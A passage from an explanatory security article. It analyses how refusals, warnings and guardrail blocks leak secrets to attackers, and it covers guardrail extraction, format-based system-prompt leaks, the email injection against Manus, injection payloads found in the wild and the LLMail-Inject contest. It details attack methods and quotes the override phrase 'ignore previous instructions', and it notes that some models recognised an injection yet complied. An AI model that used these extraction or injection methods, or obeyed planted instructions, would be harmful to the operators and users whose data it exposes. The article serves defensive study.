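If a model reacts to three-character fragments, the attacker can start with the opening three, which have 62³ = 238,328 possibilities. Once he has found them, he drops the first character and tries each possible fourth, which takes at most 62 attempts. Repeating this for all 13 remaining characters takes at most 806 attempts, for a total of at most 239,134. As with the padding oracle, he needs fewer attempts because he checks a small part of the secret at a time.

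MiMo's reaction was unreliable, so the attacker would have to repeat each probe. With a 40% refusal rate, MiMo fails to refuse a true fragment with probability 0.6 on a single probe, and with probability 0.6⁶, or about 5%, on all six of six probes. Testing every fragment one at a time, with six probes each, would take 1.4 million messages. The attacker could send far fewer by testing lists of fragments. The published examples had 26 strings each, and 9,167 such lists cover every possible opening. Sending each list six times takes about 55,000 messages, and finding the rest of the code would take several hundred more.

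This is only a calculation, and Serpa and colleagues did not extract the code this way. Their 342 conversations with 12 models about echoes and similar side channels produced no complete code. The calculation assumes that a model reacts to fragments from the middle of the code as it does to the opening, wherever they appear in the list. It also assumes that false refusals are rare, but zero refusals in 20 probes is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. Even a rate of 1% would produce about 550 false refusals in 55,000 messages, which the attacker would have to recheck.

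The calculation hardly matters for DeepSeek, because it disclosed its whole code when asked to paraphrase its instructions in Georgian. The leak is more serious for MiMo V2.6 Pro, which never disclosed its whole code.

### What the wording of a refusal adds

Serpa and colleagues published four of MiMo's replies, which differ in how much they reveal. In one, MiMo refuses to repeat any of the 26 strings. In two, it repeats 25 and leaves out the last, explaining that the omitted string overlaps with confidential information. In the fourth, it repeats all 26 but adds that it cannot confirm or deny partial matches.

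A refusal without explanation suggests that at least one of the 26 strings is right. The attacker could find out which by repeatedly halving the list, which takes up to five more rounds, or about 30 messages at six probes a round. A reply that leaves out one string identifies it immediately. If all 26 strings are equally likely, this gives the attacker log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits beyond what the refusal itself reveals. The explanation also saves the attacker from repeating the probe to rule out a chance refusal. Even the reply that refused the whole list mentioned a fragment of a protected code. DeepSeek gave no reasons, so an attacker would have to rely on how often it refused.

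The note about partial matches may also leak information. The published counts distinguish only between complying and refusing, so they understate what an attacker could learn if MiMo added such notes more often when the list contained a fragment.

### Guardrails as oracles

Developers often place a guardrail after the model to block any reply that contains a secret. In *Block Means Yes*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, Suto argues that such a guardrail can leak the secret even when it works correctly and its own rules don't contain the secret. The attacker chooses a yes-or-no question about the secret and arranges for the answer to determine whether the guardrail blocks the reply.

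Suppose the model holds a customer's four-digit PIN, and the guardrail blocks any reply that discloses one. The attacker gets the model to write out the PIN if it is below 5,000 and to write about the weather otherwise. If the guardrail blocks the reply, the PIN is below 5,000. The attacker never sees the PIN, but can find it by repeatedly halving the range, as in the earlier PIN search. This works even if the guardrail has no access to the correct PIN, because it only has to detect that a reply discloses one.

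This is much more efficient than the echo test because the attacker can choose any question. A 16-character code contains 95.3 bits, so 96 yes-or-no questions would be enough if the model applied each condition correctly and the guardrail never made a mistake. Suto's abstract gives no success rates, and AI Village's *Poster Archive* (2026) publishes posters as submitted, so the poster explains how the attack would work but does not establish how often it succeeds.

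The security company Adversa AI describes a similar weakness in Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a guarded model to reveal a password. When the filter blocked a reply, this confirmed that the reply contained the password. Questions about the password's meaning, such as whether it had to do with marine life, could also change the filter's behaviour.

In 2024, contestants were already using filters to check their guesses. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams hid six-character secrets in system prompts and protected them with filters, while other teams tried to extract them. Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. They had ten guesses per secret, and the best defences contained decoys, so attackers benefited from knowing whether an extracted string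 was the real secret. Some teams found out without using a guess, because the reply could change when it contained the true secret.

One of the winning defences made this check less useful. Its filter returned the user's own message whenever it found the secret or any of five decoys, so this reaction did not show which of the six was the secret. But attackers were allowed ten guesses, so one who had collected all six could try each of them. More decoys would have helped, but they would have made the prompt longer.

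*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) contains the most complete demonstration of extracting secrets through a filter. Some coding assistants block any output that matches their training data, to prevent the model from reproducing it. The researchers simulated such a filter on GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, and added to its blocklist 1,000 private login keys that the models had never trained on.

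To test a guess, the attacker wrote the same text many times in the prompt, which makes a language model almost certain to continue with it. If the model produced something else, the filter had probably blocked that text, which meant the guess was right. The attacker then moved on to the next token. After accepting a wrong token, the attacker soon reached a point where no continuation triggered the filter, and backtracked. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries on average. The models didn't have the keys, so all the information about them came from the filter. Although the set-up was artificial, it shows that an attacker can assemble a long secret from thousands of small confirmations.

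Attackers can also use a filter's decisions to copy its rules, but in these cases they want the data behind it. To confirm a guess, they need to see a difference between the responses for "yes" and "no", and products do not always show one clearly. Mindgard, another security company, points out that a guardrail may return an ordinary-looking apology, which an outsider may be unable to distinguish from the model's own refusal. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) studies how to detect from a system's behaviour that a guardrail was responsible. An attacker who is confirming a guess often doesn't need to know this. If "yes" produces an apology and "no" produces a remark about the weather, the attacker can tell them apart whichever component wrote the apology. Disguising the guardrail's response helps the defender mainly when the model itself refuses many of the questions, because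 both answers then lead to apologies.

### Keeping the secret out of reach

Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep anything users should not see out of the system prompt. This is the best remedy for passwords and access keys. The application can hold the database password and run queries for the model, so nothing the model does can depend on the password. But some tasks require the model to see confidential information. An assistant cannot summarise a medical letter without reading it, for example. Suto's attack also targets secrets in tools and retrieved documents, so many systems will need a further defence.

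The defence is to make the system's visible reactions independent of the secret. Vaudenay recommended checking a message's authenticity before its padding. The receiver then rejects an altered message before it checks the padding, so the rejection reveals nothing about the contents. Several other fixes left the leak in place. Encrypting the message twice didn't help, because the receiver still reported whether the padding was valid. The older protocol SSL 3.0 returned the same error for bad padding and failed authentication, but Vaudenay considered it debatable whether an attacker could still tell them apart.

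He also reported an attack by David Wagner on a scheme with a built-in integrity check. An attacker who could get the sender to add text they chose after the secret could still confirm a guess from the receiver's reaction. A chatbot with a secret in its system prompt is in a similar position, since its input contains both the secret and the attacker's text.

A language model system can come close to Vaudenay's order of checks by judging each request before the model runs. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector called AdvGuard that examines the user's queries, individually and across a session, and returns a standard denial if they look like an attempt to extract the prompt. AdvGuard reads neither the system prompt nor the model's replies, so it would make the same decision if the secret were different, and its denials cannot confirm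 a guess. The queries it allows are still a weakness because they reach a model that has the secret. The paper's threat model excludes side channels, so the study doesn't show whether AdvGuard would stop an echo test.

Developers can run the two-secret test on the model itself by sending the same input with different secrets and comparing the reactions. Because the model's answers are partly random, developers have to compare refusal rates over many runs. With twenty runs per secret, they would almost certainly detect a difference between refusal rates of 40% and zero, but they would miss a difference between 2% and zero about two times in three. A patient attacker could still exploit that smaller difference.

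### Limiting the number of questions

Limits on repeated queries slow guessing. At 100 messages a day, one account would need a year and a half to send the 55,000 messages in the calculation above, while 100 accounts would need less than six days. AdvGuard tracks behaviour within a session, but its threat model excludes attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

Ending the conversation after a suspicious query is also a weaker defense here than ending the connection was for TLS. A new TLS connection normally uses new keys, so an attacker cannot use it to continue decrypting the old message. But a new chat usually starts with the same system prompt, so the attacker can keep using what they have learned about the code. Developers could change the code regularly, but they cannot change a medical record.

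A system could instead pool the queries of all its users to catch an attacker with many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can create another oracle. They examined an image classifier defence that stores everyone's queries and rejects close repeats. An attacker who submits a picture and gets a rejection learns that somebody has probably submitted it before. In a test with 1,000 pictures that users had submitted and 1,000 that they had not, this method told the two groups apart every time.

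Query limits are most useful for long random secrets, which developers can usually keep out of the prompt anyway. They offer little protection for short secrets, because an attacker can work out a four-digit PIN with at most 14 well-chosen yes-or-no questions and can learn whether a patient has a certain diagnosis with only one.

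## Copying a guardrail from its accept and reject decisions

The attacks on filters described so far recovered data that a filter protected, such as a login key. An attacker may instead want the filter's rule, to predict whether a given text will pass. He sends many texts, records the responses and trains his own model to respond the same way. Researchers call this technique model extraction, and they call the attacker's model a substitute or surrogate. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains that the attacker doesn't need the original model's parameters or training data, and that the substitute can have a different design.

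Attackers could already copy a text classifier for a few hundred dollars in 2019. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019) copied models built on BERT, an early language model, using random sequences of words as queries. The copies performed only slightly worse than the originals.

### Why queries near the boundary teach more

*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives the example of a fraud filter that scores each transaction between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the score is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.62. An attacker who doesn't know this can try scores of 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625, and so on, halving the range that could contain the threshold with each query, as in the PIN search. After ten queries, the range is only about 0.001 wide.

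Random queries are much less efficient. Once the attacker knows that the threshold lies between 0.60 and 0.65, he can predict the answers to 19 out of 20 random queries, because they fall outside that range. After n random queries the remaining range is about 2/n wide on average, so he needs about 2,000 queries to narrow it to 0.001.

A third possible reply, such as "review needed", can also help the attacker. If the filter gives this reply only for scores close to the threshold, it stops attackers who know the threshold from getting inputs accepted just below it, but it also tells those still searching that they are near. This hardly matters when the filter uses a single score, because "accept" and "reject" already let the attacker halve the range of possible thresholds with each query. For more complicated rules, Gaikwad proves that the number of queries needed to reach an error rate ε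 can grow with 1/ε if the filter picks cases for review at random, but only with log(1/ε) if it picks those near the boundary. For an error rate of 1%, that means 100 queries compared with about 5, before constant factors. In his experiments, some attackers also received the nearest input on the other side of the boundary with each decision. They needed up to 200 times fewer queries than a published attack that used decisions alone. A guardrail that suggests the smallest acceptable rewording of a blocked request would reveal similar information.

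Text has no single score, so an attacker cannot find the guardrail's boundary by repeatedly halving a range. The attacker can instead look for texts that the copy and the original classify differently, since these show where the copy's boundary is wrong.

### The Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, used this idea to copy the safety behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Their substitute was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it on 3,600 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model abandon its safety rules, or on 4,200 prompt injections. Each round of the attack has five steps:

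1. The attacker draws a batch of prompts, and the substitute writes a reply to each.
2. The attacker sends each prompt and reply to the original system and asks it to grade the reply from 0 to 6. Refusing a harmful request earns a high grade, as does answering a harmless one well. Replies that resemble what the original would have said earn extra points.
3. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of correct answers, makes highly graded replies more likely.
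4. The attacker compares the substitute's replies with the original's and selects the prompts on which they differ most.
5. The substitute writes new prompts based on the selected ones, either by rewording one (mutation) or by merging two (crossover). These join the pool for the next round.

Reinforcement learning suits this attack because it needs only a grade to train on, and the attacker cannot see inside the original guardrail. The genetic step prevents the substitute from training mainly on prompts that it already handles like the original.

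The grades come in half points and have 13 possible values, so each can carry up to log₂ 13, or about 3.7, bits, while an accept or reject decision can carry at most one. Yao and colleagues also tested a version without grades, which trained the substitute to reproduce the original's replies. This version generally did worse. Both versions used the full text of the replies, so neither shows how well an attacker could copy a guardrail that returned only "accepted" or "rejected".

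The researchers report a cost of under $85 but don't give the number of queries. They trained for up to 600 rounds with at least eight prompts per round, which suggests 4,800 or more graded replies.

### How closely the copies matched

The paper's main result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92. The researchers measured this rate with a multiple-choice test of values covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. A high score means that the copy makes ethical choices similar to the original's, but it doesn't measure how often the two accept or reject the same prompt.

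They also measured how harmful the replies were. The table gives scores from LlamaGuard, an open safety classifier, and lower scores are safer. The last column shows copies trained with the same kind of grading, but on prompts sampled from the dataset without the genetic step.

| System and test prompts | Original | Copy, with genetic step | Copy, sampled prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, jailbreaks | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.254 |
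| DeepSeek, jailbreaks | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.290 |
| Qwen3, jailbreaks | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.301 |
| ChatGPT, injections | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.263 |
| DeepSeek, injections | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3, injections | 0.213 | 0.253 | 0.264 |

Every copy was less safe than its original by this measure, and the copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT on jailbreaks. On injections, the copies scored closer to the originals. When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the replies instead, the injection copies scored as slightly safer than the originals, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge.

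The genetic step helped in all six cases, but only slightly except with ChatGPT. This fits the argument in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) that having the right kind of data helps an attacker more than choosing queries cleverly. Anyone can download collections of jailbreaks and injections, so attackers on guardrails start with much of the data they need. Shafran and colleagues consider an attacker who wants a model that performs well, and that attacker could train a detector on the public labels without querying the original. An attacker who wants to get past a filter needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the filter, and public labels don't show what those are.

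It is also unclear how much of the copied behaviour came from a separate filter. Yao and colleagues count safety training inside the model as a guardrail, and a ChatGPT user sees the combined result of that training and any filter. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured the two separately by placing one text filter in front of two models that accept images. The filter accounted for none of the refusals when the harmful request was in an image it could not read, 41 to 45% when it read an encoded version of the request, and 99% when it read the request itself. A copy trained on refusals could therefore be based almost entirely on the model's own refusals. An attacker who wants to copy only the filter would first have to sort the refusals by origin. Hackett and Garraghan do this using the wording, timing and web headers of the responses, with an average F1 score of 98%.

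### Testing attacks offline

An attacker with a copy of the guardrail can reject bad candidates on his own computer instead of sending every failure to the real system. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a report by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that succeeded against filters from Anthropic and OpenAI by learning only whether each query was blocked. It took 660,000 queries against Anthropic and 800,000 against OpenAI. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, and it expects that repeated flags would get an ordinary account closed. With a good copy, rate limits and bans would affect only the queries used to train it and the few candidates the attacker finally submits.

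A rough calculation shows how much an imperfect copy can help an attacker. Suppose that 1% of the attacker's candidates would get past the original, and that the copy correctly predicts the original's decision on 90% of those and 90% of the rest. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 would pass the original, and the copy accepts 90 of them. It also wrongly accepts 990 of the other 9,900. If the attacker submits only candidates that the copy accepts, one in 12 succeeds instead of one in 100. The operator sees about 11 failures per success instead of 99.

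Overall agreement can be misleading. A copy that rejected everything would agree with the original on 99% of these candidates but be useless to the attacker. The attacker needs the copy to accept the rare harmful texts that the original accepts, and a test on typical prompts contains few of them. An attacker who keeps rewriting a text until the copy accepts it may also end up with a text that only the copy accepts.

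He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, measured how often attacks that fool a copy of a classifier also fool the original. They copied classifiers that sort texts by topic or sentiment, searched for misspellings that fooled the copy, and tried them on the original. Four copies of news classifiers had almost the same accuracy, 90 to 91%, but the share of attacks that also fooled the original ranged from 37 to 59%. Attacks worked on the original most often when it and the copy were both the larger version of BERT. On one set of customer reviews, 49% of the attacks prepared on a copy worked, against 18 to 28% for three methods that didn't use one.

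Yao and colleagues did not search for attacks on their copies and then try those attacks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen3, so it is still unclear how much the copies would help an attacker.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to make a copy, because many developers use open-source guardrails that anyone can download. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to identify which one a system uses by sending it harmless questions with added text that only one particular guardrail mistakes for something unsafe. If the system refuses about as often as that guardrail would, that guardrail is probably in use. The researchers correctly identified the input guardrails in every system they built for this test. Once attackers know which guardrail is in use, they can run it offline and see its internal calculations. If the developer has trained the guardrail further, the public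 version is only an approximate copy.

### From content filters to injection detectors

To copy an injection detector in the same way, an attacker must see its decisions. Someone who plants an email would therefore have to build the copy using his own account, which works only if the victim's detector has the same settings as the one on that account.

Copying a guardrail also requires that its decisions depend mainly on text the attacker controls. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whoever sends it, so a content filter can judge it by its wording. But "forward this invoice to accounts" is a normal request from the user and a possible attack when it appears in a stranger's email. A detector that classifies each text in isolation ignores this difference and is as easy to copy as a content filter. A guardrail that compares each tool call with the user's task is harder to copy,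 because an outsider usually does not know the task. Yao and colleagues' example injections are prompts typed to a chatbot, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions and reveal a password, so their results apply more to direct injection than to text hidden in documents.

Some evidence suggests that offline preparation works against injection detectors. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six detection systems, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. The researchers used offline models to find which words mattered most, and this raised their success rate against systems they could not inspect. The result supports offline testing in general, whether or not the offline model is a copy of the target.

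### Defences against copying

Yao and colleagues propose three defences but test none of them. Operators could monitor traffic for probing, withhold or blur responses to suspicious queries, or keep changing the guardrail's rules.

Monitoring has to cover many accounts together. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reports that three Chinese AI companies made over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities, not its filters, but one of them, DeepSeek, also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, much as Yao and colleagues had their targets do. Anthropic recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and tens of thousands of similar prompts. But even the smallest campaign involved over 150,000 exchanges, and copying a guardrail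 with a few thousand queries would be much harder to notice.

He and colleagues tested two ways of giving attackers less information. When the classifiers returned only a decision, without probabilities, the copies were nearly as accurate as before, but the share of attacks that carried over fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. Many guardrails already return only a decision. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a guardrail with more detailed output, warns that attackers could use scores or markings of the offending words to probe a filter. Adding random noise to the probabilities reduced that share further, to between 17 and 33%, but it also made the classifiers themselves 8 to 35 percentage points less accurate, which would be unacceptable in most guardrails. Yao and colleagues suggest making only the responses to suspicious queries less precise, which would spare ordinary users if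 the operator could tell their queries from attackers' queries.

Changing a guardrail's rules makes an existing copy less accurate, but the attacker can retrain it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a new copy costs $85, operators would have to change the rules very often to make copying expensive, and each change could block legitimate requests that used to pass.

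## Tests of deployed assistants that learned from refusals and warnings

Security companies attack AI products, at the owner's request or through bug bounty programmes, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Two such tests became public in autumn 2026. Quarkslab got a customer support assistant to reveal its inner workings after about 130 failed attempts. Salt Labs saw a warning from the agent Manus, then found an injection that took effect before the warning appeared.

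### 130 failures and a change of format

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes Quarkslab's test of an assistant in a customer's pre-production environment, where companies try out software before release. The testers made more than 200 attempts. In the first 129, they tried without success to get the assistant to say something about itself. They attached such questions to legitimate ones, wrote fake debugging output, planted fake tool results and used known tricks for extracting a system prompt. They then stopped asking about the assistant and only specified the format of its answer. Attempt 130 failed too, but attempt 131 produced a leak.

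The format was JSON, which programs use to exchange data as labelled fields. El Yadini illustrates the effect with a question about an insurance claim. The assistant writes an ordinary reply if the user asks for prose, but if the user asks for raw JSON, it prints the unprocessed output of the tool that looked up the claim. The model needs that output for either answer, but it has to select from it to write prose.

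To protect the customer's identity, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a replica, the chatbot of an invented health insurer. The replica shows how the leak works, but not how often the attack succeeded against the original. The attack has six stages:

1. The testers discover the router, a component that passes each message to one of several specialised agents.
2. They obtain the agents' configuration.
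3. They obtain the output of the safety classifier.
4. They see a tool call with its arguments, which shows what the tool is called and what inputs it takes.
5. They obtain internal procedures meant for support staff.
6. They go through the rest of the knowledge base. In the original test, a small script did this one subject at a time.

The classifier's output is especially useful to an attacker because it shows at once whether a rewording helped, which the attacker would otherwise have to infer from many refusals. A list of tools is also valuable. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a 2025 attack on Manus in which a researcher first read the agent's system prompt to see what tools it had. The attack then used a tool that could make an internal server reachable from the internet without anyone's approval.

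It is hard to say how much the failures helped Quarkslab. They all involved questions about the assistant, so a tester could conclude that this subject triggered the refusals and look for requests that avoided it. But testers working through a long list of techniques would probably have tried output formats anyway. Measuring the value of the refusals would require a comparison with testers who couldn't see them.

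The assistant's reactions varied by chance, so the testers repeated promising messages in new sessions until they worked reliably. Repetition also helps rule out data the model made up, because invented details tend to change between sessions.

### Why the rule missed the answer

The replica's only protection against such questions is a rule in its system prompt about what to refuse. The rule doesn't apply to a customer's question about a claim, whatever format the customer wants, because the question isn't about the assistant. The server then sends the customer whatever the model writes. El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix.

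An output filter has to cover everything the model can write, including text outside the chat. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes an assistant that replied in chat only with fixed sentences but filled in forms at the user's request. Testers extracted its system prompt through the text it could write outside the chat. Attackers can also use a filter that visibly blocks some replies as an oracle, as in Suto's PIN example. For tool results, developers can remove internal fields before the model receives them, so that no choice of output format can reveal those fields.

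### Refusing a direct request but answering a formatted one

In *Automated Framework to Evaluate and Harden LLM System Instructions against Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) measured how much protection a refusal gives when the attacker asks for the information in another format. They wrote 80 system prompts for assistants in areas such as finance and health care, each with confidential contents such as an access key. They kept the 46 whose confidential contents none of the four test models disclosed when asked directly. They then asked each model to print its system instruction in a particular format, changing only the name of the format between requests. A language model judged whether each reply disclosed any part of the instruction, even in paraphrase.

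The table shows the percentage of the 46 instructions that leaked, before and after the researchers reworded them.

| Requested format | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAML | 96 → 63 | 85 → 35 | 61 → 4 | 89 → 54 |
| TOML | 91 → 41 | 87 → 28 | 63 → 7 | 87 → 61 |
| JSON | 24 → 4 | 59 → 11 | 37 → 7 | 67 → 57 |
| Morse code | 7 → 2 | 20 → 0 | 9 → 0 | 15 → 13 |
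| Base64 | 9 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 2 | 9 → 4 |

YAML and TOML, two common formats for configuration files, leaked far more than Morse code and Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. This happened even though Morse code and Base64 disguise the text much better and the researchers used only formats that the model had produced correctly in a trial. Sahu and colleagues infer that the models treated a request for YAML as a harmless formatting job.

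An attacker can also try several formats in turn. The researchers report a 98% leak rate for structured formats as a group on GPT-4.1-mini. They call this an average, but it is higher than the rate for any structured format they list, so it is probably the share of instructions that leaked in at least one format.

The change of format may not explain the whole difference between the formatted requests and the direct questions. According to the researchers, the direct questions asked for confidential details such as the key, while the formatted requests asked for the whole instruction. A plain-text request for the whole instruction would have been a better comparison.

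The researchers had a reasoning model reword the instructions by adding explicit rules, including one that confidentiality overrides any other request. This worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Llama 3 8B still leaked more than half of the instructions in each of the three structured formats. However, they also used a different judge for the reworded instructions, which may account for part of the drop in leaks.

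All four models are weak by the standards of late 2026. In the Nevan tests, 50 models kept their code secret from an attacker who could ask for translations and paraphrases, which is much like asking for another format. Quarkslab's target also kept its system prompt secret, even when the testers used format tricks to try to extract it. But it revealed the other material it worked with once the testers stopped asking about the assistant itself.

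### The warning from Manus

Quarkslab's testers typed to the assistant as its users. Salt Labs instead tested an indirect injection, as TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported in October 2026. The researchers sent an email with a hidden instruction to a Gmail account connected to Manus, which flagged the instruction as malicious in its reply. They concluded that Manus had begun to follow the instruction rather than treating the email as mere data, and that a security mechanism had then recognised the action as dangerous and interrupted it.

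A warning alone does not prove that an assistant had started to carry out an instruction. In the INFUSE example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a planted instruction a social engineering attempt without starting to carry it out. But the Salt Labs researchers' interpretation led them to look for an instruction that the mechanism in Manus would not detect in time. They tried several encodings and eventually used a rare way of disguising program code. Manus apparently set out to decode the text, but decoding it meant running it on the server. The code was a harmless test, and its output confirmed that it had run. Manus warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says that it has been fixed.

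When nearly all attacks fail, an attacker who can read a model's warnings can learn much more from whether a warning appears than from whether the attack works. Khodayari and colleagues asked models to summarise web pages that contained real injections. In 800 runs, closed-source models pointed out the injection 25.1% of the time and followed it 0.6% of the time. At these rates, the formula for H(p) gives about 0.81 bits per attempt for learning whether a warning appeared and about 0.05 bits for learning whether the attack worked.

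A user who sees a warning cannot assume that the attack failed. In six of the study's 5,200 runs, a model recognised the injection and complied anyway, for example by switching to German.

### What criminals could repeat

If the support chat is open to the public, an attacker is in almost the same position as Quarkslab's testers because he can read the same replies. The main difference is that the testers had permission, whereas a live service might close an attacker's account after a hundred suspicious messages.

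The Manus attack takes more preparation. Manus shows its warning to the owner of the mailbox, so a stranger who sends a clumsy email learns nothing and may alert the victim. He would first have to refine the email on his own account, and the finished version would work only as long as the victims' agents handled email the way his did.

There is little evidence that criminals do this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that Cisco's Talos researchers studied logs from criminals' own computers and found no sophisticated encoding, though some criminals switched models after a refusal. These criminals were using AI tools for their own work, not injecting instructions into other people's tools.

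In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to SecurityWeek, the results included pranks, search engine optimisation, attempts to deter AI agents and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes a passage in which Google reports few advanced attacks and infers that attackers had not yet used published research at scale. But an archive of public pages would not contain an email that someone refined on a private account and sent to a few victims.

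### Ten payloads from live websites

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint in the same month, describes one payload from each of ten websites. Two are meant to get money from agents that can make payments, one through a $5,000 PayPal transfer and the other through a donation link. Another contains a command to delete what appears to be a backup directory. A fourth contains a request for a secret API key, a password that programs use to access a service. It also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking contests, so it may be part of a puzzle.

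Other payloads look more like self-promotion, protest or jokes. One contains instructions for AI systems to credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows". Another contains a claim that the copyright owner has forbidden any answer and a request for a poem about corn instead.

The ten cases show that people plant injections on live sites, some of them with criminal aims, but not that any agent obeyed or that anyone lost money.

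Sewani sees signs of organised testing. One site has a hidden paragraph that Sewani attributes to a template shared by several actors. Sewani thinks it may be a harmless probe to find out which AI systems are vulnerable before stronger payloads follow. But if a visitor's assistant obeys the paragraph, only the visitor sees the resulting summary, so whoever wrote the paragraph would learn nothing.

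Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes Sewani's view that the PayPal payload is too specific to be a probe, since it gives the exact amount, link and steps. These details show what the payload's author wanted to happen, but not whether the author had tested the wording. To find repeated refinement, researchers would need successive versions of a payload and some sign that its author changed it because an earlier version failed.

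Refined payloads are also hard to find by searching for stock phrases. Forcepoint looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases of this kind. An attacker who had reworded a payload to get past filters would probably have removed such phrases, and disguised code like that in the Manus test need not contain any. Malicious sites can also show an injection only to AI agents, so that ordinary crawlers don't see it.

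Within these limits, Khodayari and colleagues found much more copying than refinement. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection at that time. Many attackers seem to copy a known phrase onto a page and leave it there. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't check whether the injection's wording had stayed the same.

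People who plant injections to detect bots receive answers. In 2,499 cases, they ask any AI that reads the text to include a particular word or phrase in its response. Site owners put such requests in sign-up pages and other forms, so an agent that obeys sends the word or phrase back to them. About 600 other injections contain instructions for the agent to reveal itself in another way, such as by contacting an outside server. A criminal could use the same method to find agents that follow planted instructions.

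## The LLMail-Inject contest: attacking an email assistant without seeing its replies

In the LLMail-Inject contest, which opened in December 2024, entrants played the attacker by planting instructions in emails to a simulated assistant. Microsoft organised it with researchers from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and ETH Zurich. Entrants could not read what the assistant wrote, but after each attempt they learned which stages of the attack had worked. The organisers' paper, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), records 461,640 attempts by 839 participants over two phases.

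### The assistant and its defences

In each attempt, a simulated user asked the assistant about their email, for instance by requesting a summary of the latest messages about a project. The emails the assistant read could include the entrant's. To succeed, the entrant had to make the assistant send an email the user had not asked for, to an address and with content the organisers had specified.

Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) lists 40 levels, each combining one of four scenarios, one of five defences and one of two models. In the first scenario the assistant read two emails, and in the second it read ten. The third added a search that picked out relevant emails, so entrants had to write an email that the search would select. In the fourth, entrants also had to make the assistant reveal a budget figure from the user's inbox.

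The models were Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which had the training in ranking instructions that Wallace and colleagues describe. Both are now long out of date. The defences were:

- Spotlighting, which marks the email text as data.
- Prompt Shields, a classifier trained to recognise injections from their text.
- TaskTracker, which compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails and looks for signs that it has drifted from the user's task.
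- An LLM judge, a language model with instructions to decide whether a text contains an attack.
- All four together.

Entrants knew which defence they faced. They could submit attempts by hand or through a program, within rate limits, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

### What entrants learned from each attempt

After every attempt, the contest website reported five results: whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether the email had escaped detection, whether the assistant had called the email tool, whether the address was right and whether the content was right.

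The overall winner, who competed alone and solved 36 of the 40 levels, wanted to see the assistant's replies too, because real attackers would first test on their own accounts, where they could read them. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) acknowledges that some real attackers can see replies, but says entrants often succeeded without them. Entrants still learned far more from the five results than a stranger learns by emailing a real victim.

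Learning the result of each stage can turn one long search into several short ones. Suppose an attack has to pass four stages, a different part of the email decides each stage, and the attacker has ten versions of each part. That makes 10,000 possible emails. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked may have to try all of them. One who learns which stages worked can find the right version of one part at a time, in at most 40 attempts. The padding oracle attack is fast for the same reason.

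Tsun-Han Chiang, who came fourth, made this kind of adjustment. Chiang found that imitating the marker tokens that separate the roles in a conversation made attacks more successful. But the LLM judge recognised the imitations, so Chiang tried HTML, which uses many of the same symbols. An attacker can make such a change without seeing a reply, because the detection result shows that the disguise needs to change rather than the instruction.

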